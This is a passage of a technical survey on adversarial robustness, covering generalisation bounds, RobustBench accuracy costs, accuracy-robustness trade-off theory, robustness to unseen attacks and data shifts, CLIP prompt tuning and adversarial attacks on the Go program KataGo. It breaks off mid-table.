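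Adversarial training breaks this argument because its loss is not smooth: the gradient can jump after a tiny change in the weights, as it did in Dong and colleagues' experiments with random labels. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, used the same limit on the jump, written here as 2εK′ because K already stands for the Lipschitz constant. Every update can now push the two runs apart by up to 2εK′α, even on a shared example. This gives

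expected gap ≤ L · (2εK′ + 2L/n) · αT

Only the second term shrinks as the number of examples grows. Xing and colleagues had earlier applied a general bound for non-smooth losses, which limits the distance between the weights to order Lα√T + LαT/n. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound doesn't contain ε, so it is the same for a negligible attack and a strong one. They also proved a lower bound on the instability that grows as ε√T.

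The bound fits much of what happens when CIFAR-10 networks train repeatedly on the same images. Overfitting gets worse with longer training and larger ε, and early stopping helps. The bound fits poorly when there are millions of generated images, because longer training then raises robust test accuracy. When nearly every image is new, performance hardly differs between training and test images from the same source, but the bound still grows with T. It can still be correct as an upper limit, but it doesn't account for repetition.

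The formula above also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of neural networks. In their benchmark PRBench, Zhang and colleagues give a version without that assumption, and it too grows in proportion to T. It still does so when the attack's radius is zero, so this version can't by itself explain why adversarial training generalises worse than normal training.

Other papers have extended the analysis. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives bounds that depend on the data distribution as well as ε. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) finds a similar dependence on ε and training time when several computers train a model together without a central server. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses a smoothed version of the loss to make training more stable.

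### When fitting the training data does no harm

Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still generalises well. Under some conditions, this also happens in adversarial training.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved it for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh them against one another. As in Li and Li's setting, one patch carries the signal and the others contain noise. Let m be the size of the signal, s the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and τ the adversary's ℓ2 radius for each patch. After training to a robust loss near zero, the network satisfies

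robust test error ≤ e^(−C(m − τ)²/s²)

for some constant C. Suppose the limit without an attack is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. An attack that can remove half of the signal raises it to e^(−5), or 0.7%. If the attack can remove 90%, the limit is 82%, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

The size of the perturbations also affects what the transformer learns. With small perturbations, training is much like normal training, and the attention mechanism learns to pick out the signal. With larger ones, attention stays almost uniform across the patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalise well, but it needs a stronger signal or more training examples.

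Li and Li reached the opposite conclusion from similar data, probably because their adversary can remove almost all of the signal. Memorising the noise is then the easier way to fit the training examples. Other results also depend on the conditions. According to the vision-transformer paper, earlier work proved that benign overfitting occurs under moderate attacks for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Hao and Zhang (2024) found that fitting substantial label noise makes regression models steeper and more vulnerable.

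The vision-transformer theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at its usual size. It requires each patch to contain more values than the square of the number of training examples, multiplied by further factors. For 50,000 images, that is more than 2.5 billion values per patch, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

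## Surveys of published models and the accuracy cost of robustness

The proved bounds are too loose to predict the size of the gaps in real networks, so the figures have to come from published networks. The RobustBench leaderboard collects many of these but doesn't list the accuracy of a comparable network trained normally, so readers can't tell how much making a network robust lowered its standard accuracy.

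Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up that missing figure for nearly all of the leaderboard's 186 models, which date from 2018 to 2024. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation set.

| Track | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Standard-to-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 34.05 |
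| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 15.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 34.49 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 26.43 |

One figure caption in the paper gives the highest standard accuracy in the first track as 64%, which can't be right because the mean is 87.49%. The first track includes four defences whose robust accuracy fell below 2% under AutoAttack. Without them, the track's mean robust accuracy is 55.7%.

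Theoretical work calls the quantity in the last column boundary error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits robust error into standard error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

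### What the robustness cost

The accuracy cost depends heavily on which normally trained network serves as the reference. The table gives the mean cost in percentage points.

| Track | Against the best classifier of any kind | Against a matched network | Exact matches only | Number of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 41 of 96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 9 of 20 |
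| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 10 of 38 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 30 of 30 |

Comparing robust networks with the best classifiers overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best classifiers also have better designs and often more training data. Comparing each robust network with a normally trained one of the same design is fairer, and shows a drop of 3.5 to 17.5 points. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, because Bunzel used a related design when nobody had published the normal accuracy of the same one.

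These substitutes matter most for the strongest models. Many of them use a very large wide residual network, and the substitute is a smaller one with 95.34% standard accuracy. Another small network in the same reference list has 96.0%, so 95.34% is probably too low an estimate for the large network when trained normally. This may be the only reason the leading ℓ2 model appears 0.17 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart.

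Estimates of the accuracy loss are also imprecise when the robust and undefended networks have exactly the same design. One design is listed at 96.0% in Bunzel's list but at 94.78% in RobustBench's own entry for an undefended model. A robust network of that design has 92.44% standard accuracy, so the loss is 3.6 points relative to Bunzel's figure or 2.3 relative to RobustBench's.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. The ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models all use generated images, which the leaderboard doesn't count as extra data, while the reference networks generally had only the original training set. Carmon and colleagues found that extra images help normal training too, so a comparison using the same training data would probably show a larger loss of accuracy for these ten models.

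### The current leader

Bunzel lists a network with 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust on CIFAR-10. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' record network with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. The 75.28% was measured with AutoAttack, but RobustBench also reports a stronger attack, adapted to MeanSparse, which lowers the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy under any attack, so the original network leads, with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy.

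MeanSparse also seemed to raise the robust accuracy of an earlier CIFAR-10 network, from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, robust accuracy seemed to rise from 42.66% to 44.78%, but fell to 42.25% under the stronger attack. In all three cases the modified network was slightly less robust than the original, so the apparent progress came from a weakness in the test.

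No newer model had taken the lead by mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, and Bunzel noted in July that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or fewer researchers may simply be submitting their models.

Some entries avoid much of the loss in standard accuracy by combining a robust classifier with a normally trained one. On CIFAR-100, one such combination has 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. However, the combination also used extra data.

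### Limits of comparing published models

A leaderboard contains the results researchers chose to submit, usually their best, so its averages don't represent a typical training run or the best possible result. One unusual entry can also distort a range. The largest drop in accuracy in the first track, 54.77 points, comes from a five-layer network trained for provable robustness, whose standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

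Published models also differ in size, data, training method and age, so the correlation between accuracy and robustness across them can be positive or negative. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, by contrast, accuracy has risen since Mądry and colleagues' network both without an attack, from 87.14% to 93.68%, and under attack, from 44.04% to 73.71%.

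In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) criticise the survey of 18 networks for comparing different designs. They kept the design fixed and changed only the number of training images, from 250 to 40,000. More images made the network more accurate without making it less robust. A controlled experiment like this is much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of published models, though theirs used small networks and simple images.

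Leaderboards also omit robust training accuracy, so they can't show the robust generalisation gap. A network with 53% robust test accuracy might withstand attacks on all of its training images or on only 60% of them. Surveys can't show whether robustness necessarily reduces clean accuracy, which theorists have disputed since 2018.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

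x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise
x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label for 99.9% of inputs. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the attack, but it is right only 95% of the time.

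A classifier could try to use both sources of information, and the theorem limits how far this can work:

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because some attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs of the other class. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features to the right one. An adversary can produce the same combination by reversing the weak features of an input from the opposite class. A classifier that is right about these rare ordinary inputs must be wrong about the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common.

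More data can't help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier. Using only the strong feature gives 95% accuracy with and without an attack.

Stutz and colleagues object that the adversary in this task can change the true label. With the numbers above, when the strong feature is +1 and the weak features average −0.03, ordinary inputs of class −1 outnumber those of class +1 by more than three million to one. If an attack turns an input of class +1 into such a case, the definition of robust accuracy still requires the answer +1.

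Tsipras and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people, who choose the labels of photographs, may ignore weak patterns that a network can use. A perturbation could then reverse those patterns without changing what a person sees. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with non-robust features show that networks do use such patterns, but they don't show that an accurate classifier has to.

### A cost that comes from limited data

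Adversarial training can also lower standard accuracy even when a perfectly robust and accurate rule exists. Raghunathan and colleagues built an example in 2019 in which almost all inputs are whole numbers and the correct output equals the input. Small shifts of an input must leave the output unchanged, so the correct function is a staircase. With 40 training examples, normal training fits a straight line through the whole numbers and does well on most new inputs. Robust training has to fit the flat steps around the training examples, and its predictions between them are poor. With 25,000 examples, robust training learns the full staircase and has a lower error than normal training. The training loss is convex, so a failure to find its minimum can't explain the result.

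Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, analysed the same problem in linear regression without noise. They assumed that the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data, and showed that adding even a correct example can increase the error. For example, if the true weights for two coordinates are (1, 0) and the training data reveals neither, the learner sets both to zero. Adding an example with input (1, 1) and correct output 1 changes the smallest weights that fit to (½, ½), which improves the first weight but makes the second one wrong.

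Whether this helps depends on how much the inputs vary. If both coordinates have a variance of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second coordinate has a variance of 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, because the same mistake in that coordinate's weight adds ten times as much to the error.

Unlabelled inputs reveal these variances. Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues used with pseudo-labels, keeps the robust model's predictions close to the normal model's on unlabelled inputs. In the example with unequal variances, it changes the weights to (10/11, 1/11) and reduces the error to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model never has a higher standard error than the normal model it starts from, and its robust error equals its standard error.

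Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to PGD training on CIFAR-10 raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Normal training on the original images reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%, so the gap shrank from 7.9 to 3.4 points. But normal training with the same extra photographs reached 96.4%, which left a gap of 4.6 points when both methods used the same data. The proof doesn't fully apply to neural networks trained on a finite number of images.

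The accuracy cost also depends on the type of perturbation. When the adversary could only rotate and shift CIFAR-10 images, training on the worst of ten random changes raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how the loss of standard accuracy changes with the amount of training data. In both of their papers, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss shrank as the subsets grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, and lowered it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues did not see this drop on MNIST, and attribute the difference to a change in the network's starting weights that improved training.

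### Classes that are far apart

Some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable if an adversary could turn a cat photograph into one that might equally well show a dog. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested for this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212, so at least one colour value differed by 54 of its 255 steps, whereas the adversary can change each value by only 8.

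They proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after a perturbation smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

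Building this classifier requires knowing every possible image of every class, but a learner has only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to an image from another class than to any other image from its own. Classifying it by its nearest training image would then give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also used separated classes in their proof that robust classifiers can require enormous networks.

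Yang and colleagues' training results confirm that separation between classes doesn't make robust learning easy. The table shows the results of PGD training alongside the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class, divided by 2ε. A ratio above 1 means the classes are separated. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | ε | Distance ÷ 2ε | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalisation gap (points) | Accuracy cost (points) |
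|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 4.1 | 97.21% | 2.67 | −0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 1.8 | 54.17% | 25.74 | 4.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 3.5 | 43.51% | 49.94 | 10.30 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 22 | 82.25% | 8.23 | 3.14 |

The CIFAR-10 classes are about twice as well separated as those of SVHN, yet CIFAR-10 has the larger gap and the larger cost. (The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet distances leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.)

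Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of robust networks to poor generalisation and tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout reduced the robust generalisation gap of a TRADES network from 33.33 to 7.91 points and raised robust test accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41% and standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. On CIFAR-10, it also helped TRADES but slightly lowered the robust test accuracy of plain PGD training.

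### When more data widens the difference

Chen and colleagues proved that more data can widen the difference between robust and normal models. They used the two-Gaussian model, with centres at μ and −μ in each coordinate and noise of size σ. Both learners again start from the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The normal learner gives every coordinate the maximum weight, with the same sign as that coordinate's average. The robust learner does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value. Otherwise it gives the coordinate zero weight, because an adversary could cancel its contribution.

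For μ = 1 and σ = 2, the table shows the difference in test loss without an attack, as a percentage of the limit that it approaches when ε is larger than μ.

| Training examples | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 16 | 38% | 53% |
| 100 | 31% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 98% |

With one example, noise usually pushes the average well beyond ε, so both learners choose the same weight, whether right or wrong. More examples bring the average closer to 1. If ε is 1.1, the robust learner then ignores the coordinate almost every time, and further data doesn't change this. If ε is 0.9, it often ignores the coordinate at first, but with enough data the average settles above ε and the difference between the learners disappears.

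These percentages don't translate directly into accuracy. The loss, −y(w·x), keeps falling as y(w·x) grows, even when no prediction changes. With thousands of coordinates, a learner that ignores a third of them could still classify almost every input correctly.

### How the results fit together

The theorems don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about the attack and the data.

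| Result | Can the attack cancel or reverse useful evidence? | Data available | Cost with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Yes, all but one feature | Any amount | Remains |
| Chen and colleagues, ε above μ | Yes | Any amount | Grows towards a limit |
| Chen and colleagues, ε below μ | Not on average | Any amount | Rises at first, then vanishes |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | No | Limited | Vanishes |
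| Yang and colleagues | No | Every possible image known | None |

Robust models' loss of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius seems to be due mostly to limited data. The leading network's standard accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's undefended model, and 2.7 points below the 96.4% from normal training with extra photographs, so the early loss of 7.9 points was largely avoidable. The loss is still much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class. One would expect this if data were the main constraint, although CIFAR-100's classes are also harder to tell apart.

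A small part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness may be real, because in Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, people no longer recognised the original class in some attacked images. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between existing photographs, so their result doesn't rule out such ambiguous images between those photographs.

Adversarial training also loses some accuracy without gaining robustness. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a perturbation of only 0.8/255. Training with weaker perturbations on these images raised standard accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Weakening the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

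## Tests with attacks or data that were absent from training

The robust accuracies on the leaderboard are measured on test images that resemble the training images, using attacks of the kind the networks trained against. Outside a benchmark, photographs may come from a different source, and an attacker may warp a picture instead of adding faint noise to it. In terms of robust risk, new data change the distribution D, and new attacks change the perturbation set B(x).

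In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of new data and new attacks separately. One of their networks, an 18-layer residual network with PGD training, classified 49.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the usual ℓ∞ attack. Under the same kind of attack, its accuracy was 30.2% on images that came from other sources or had added blur, fog or other corruptions. On the original test images, its accuracy averaged 27.9% over six attacks that weren't in its training. Each change therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points, in addition to the robust generalisation gap, which was 25.0 points for a similar network in Zhang and colleagues' PRBench.

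### Perturbations of an unfamiliar kind

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks, and tested them on all eight. Some attacks are much stronger than others, so they scored each network relative to what training against the same attack can achieve:

score = 100 × (the network's accuracy, summed over six attack sizes) / (the best accuracy from training against that attack, summed over the same sizes)

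The table shows the scores after ℓ∞ training. The unseen attacks are an ℓ1 attack, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a striped noise called Gabor noise.

| ℓ∞ training radius | Standard accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
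| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against small ℓ∞ perturbations helps against all the attacks, but training with a radius above 8/255 makes the network worse against the unseen ones. A test with only ℓ∞ attacks would miss this. Lower standard accuracy can't fully explain the decline, because a network trained against large ℓ2 perturbations scored 50.5 against the unseen attacks despite a standard accuracy of only 68.3%.

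A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) tests models with eight attacks on the full ImageNet. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixel values. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the kaleidoscope attack adjusts coloured polygons laid over the picture. A human study checked that people could still recognise the images.

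| Network | Adversarial training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞, 4/255 | Mean over eight unseen attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
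| DINOv2 | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The adversarially trained transformer loses 20 points under the attack used in its training and an average of 51 under unseen attacks. DINOv2, a large network that learned general features from unlabelled images, does slightly better against unseen attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 has no ℓ∞ robustness but still scores 19.2% against unseen attacks, so resistance to one type of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

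The average also makes the defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one method that works, as *Position* (2025) points out. Talluri's audit found the same problem with different norms.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, but for their ResNet-50 networks the advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Under that attack, the ℓ2 network had 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞ network had 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. Kang and colleagues' results also favour ℓ2 training, with a best mean score of 50.7 compared with 42.3 for ℓ∞ training, but their set of attacks also included JPEG.

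### Training against several attacks

Training against two attacks instead of one helped little, if at all, in experiments by Kang and colleagues. They perturbed each training image with both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 attack, and updated the network on whichever version had the higher loss. This took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best mean score against unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 attacks was worse than training against ℓ1 alone at the same size.

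Li and colleagues tested a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2, colour-changing and pixel-shifting attacks. Its average accuracy was 25.0% under four attacks that don't limit the norm of pixel changes, compared with 19.1% for the PGD-trained network. But it had been trained against two of those four attacks, so part of the improvement isn't generalisation. Its accuracy was also lower under the standard ℓ∞ attack, at 39.9% compared with 49.4%. A network trained against only the pixel-shifting attack had almost no ℓ∞ robustness (0.1%), so robustness failed to transfer to ℓ∞ attacks as well as from them.

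Some broader training methods do better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested one that learns to generate training perturbations covering several norms. On the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, it reached 51.1% accuracy against unseen attacks, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained against a single norm. That baseline looks too low, because in another of the paper's comparisons, networks of the same design reached 41.5% with ℓ∞ training and 45.8% with ℓ2 training. The gain over those networks is five to ten points. Combining ℓ∞ training with PixMix, a method of altering training images, gave a similar gain, raising accuracy from 41.4% to 47.4%.

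### New data under the familiar attack

To test models on new data, Li and colleagues used four alternative test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They tested 706 models, most of them adversarially trained. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns are predictions for a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set.

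| Training | Fall on new data | Fall under new attacks | Predicted ceiling, new data | Predicted ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

New data lower robust accuracy more than standard accuracy. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study, standard accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original test images to 76.0% on new ones, and robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 22.5 points on the original images and 31.6 points on the new ones.

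Robust accuracy on the original test set predicts robust accuracy on most new data well. For most of the shifts in data, a straight line relating the two explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The fit was worse for noise, fog and contrast changes, and some models fell far below the line. One training method lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with nine for the average model.

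Predictions of robustness to a new attack are more accurate when the attack resembles the one used in training. A linear fit explained more than 70% of the variation when only the radius or the norm changed. For CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training, it explained almost none under the pixel-shifting attack or under one of the attacks that use a neural network to limit how different the image looks.

The ceilings come from extending these lines to 100% robust accuracy, about 30 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 model in the study. A new training method could also depart from the trend. Hypersphere embedding, which changes how a network compares its features with the classes, gave only 53.8% accuracy under the familiar attack but 46.2% under the new ones, about 16 points above the line. This may be real progress, but researchers have tested the new attacks much less thoroughly than AutoAttack, so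 some of the 16 points could come from the attacks failing to find perturbations that fool the model.

### Classes that were absent from training

A more demanding test uses classes that were absent from training. An ordinary classifier can't be tested this way because it has no output for a new class. CLIP, a vision-language model, compares an image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so anyone can add a class by writing its name.

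In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt tuning, which replaces the words around the class name with numbers learned from training images. They trained on 16 attacked images per class and tested on other classes from the same datasets. With an earlier method, APT, the loss under attack rose on the new classes but stayed steady or fell on the trained classes, even for test images. This differs from robust overfitting, in which test performance declines on the trained classes.

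They attribute the rise to shortcuts, patterns that help resist attacks on the trained classes but don't apply to other classes. Their method, ADAPT, also trains "decoy" prompts to classify attacked images while staying unlike ordinary descriptions. One penalty keeps the main prompt's average text representation at right angles to the decoy's, and another keeps the main prompt close to a hand-written description.

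The table gives averages over 11 datasets at ε = 4/255, with robust accuracy measured by 100-step PGD. TeCoA is an adversarially trained version of CLIP that was not tuned on these classes.

| Method | Standard, trained classes | Standard, new classes | Robust, trained classes | Robust, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 44.51% | 42.16% | 14.62% | 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% | 30.13% | 27.40% | 10.96% |
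| ADAPT | 60.04% | 38.98% | 27.48% | 15.65% |

ADAPT's standard accuracy is 21.1 points lower on new classes than on the trained classes, and its robust accuracy is 11.8 points lower. These are relative falls of 35% and 43%, so robustness carries over somewhat less well. However, most of the fall in robust accuracy comes from additional mistakes that ADAPT makes even without an attack. Of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, it also classifies about 46% correctly under attack on the trained classes and about 40% on the new ones. If that share had stayed at 46%, robust accuracy on the new classes would have been 17.8%, so weaker resistance to the attack accounts for only about two of the 11.8 points.

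TeCoA's robust accuracy is slightly higher on the new classes than on the trained ones, so the new classes aren't inherently harder. Compared with TeCoA, ADAPT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the trained classes but doesn't improve it on the new ones, where it mainly prevents the loss of robust accuracy that APT causes. The decoys explain about half of ADAPT's improvement over APT on the new classes. Without the penalty that separates the main prompt from the decoys, robust accuracy on the new classes was 13.16%.

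A stronger attack lowers the figures without changing this picture. Over ten of the datasets, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies on new classes of about 13.8% for ADAPT and 14.5% for TeCoA. (The paper lists 12.59% and 13.18%, apparently because it divided the totals for ten datasets by eleven.)

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The image classifiers above make many mistakes even without an attack. Go programs are a useful comparison because they play far better than people. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learns by playing against itself and picks moves by combining a neural network with a search. Search is measured in "visits", and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026).

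*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, even though it loses to human amateurs. In this "cyclic attack", the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and the adversary captures it.

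KataGo's developer responded with a mild form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. For the first of the other two, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety by local rules that fail on large rings.

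| Program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
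| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers worked.)

After nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It had never faced the final adversary in the table, which came after its last round of training. Training that adversary took 26% of the computation spent on the program, and training the separate adversary took less than 5%. The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more, but every defended program lost most of its games to some new adversary in at least one setting.

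Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the cyclic attack, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. People see little difference between these versions and can defend against all of them about equally well, so the losses are more like failure on new examples of a known attack than failure on a new kind of attack. The gift attack is a different kind, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from capturing a stone back.

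Adversarial training is also less thorough in Go than in image classification. PGD training attacks the current network before every update, but the Go programs trained either against an adversary that stayed fixed throughout each round or on a set of positions supplied by the developer. Producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, and that finding attacks with less computation would help to build such a collection. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also gives some reason for hope, because adapting the adversary took more computation per percentage point of win rate once KataGo had some adversarial training. Nobody has yet shown that either idea works at the necessary scale.

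There seems to be no later published test of a stronger defence. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie told a livestream audience in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing weak, messy moves. He gave no win rates and didn't name a program version, so his claim is only weak evidence that current programs are still vulnerable.

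### More data of the old kind

Extra training images narrow the robust generalisation gap, but even an unlimited number may not help against a different attack. Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both equal the label y (+1 or −1), and the training attack can change each feature by at most 0.5. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is always right under this attack, and so is one that uses only the sign of x₂, so the training examples give no reason to prefer either, however many there are. If a new attack can change x₂ by 2 but can't change x₁, the first classifier is still always right, while the second is always wrong.

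Real attacks have more in common than these two do, so extra training images do help somewhat. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the published TRADES network, which was trained without extra images, and Wang and colleagues' network of similar size, which was trained on millions of generated images.

| CIFAR-10 test | TRADES, no extra images | With generated images | Gain (points) |
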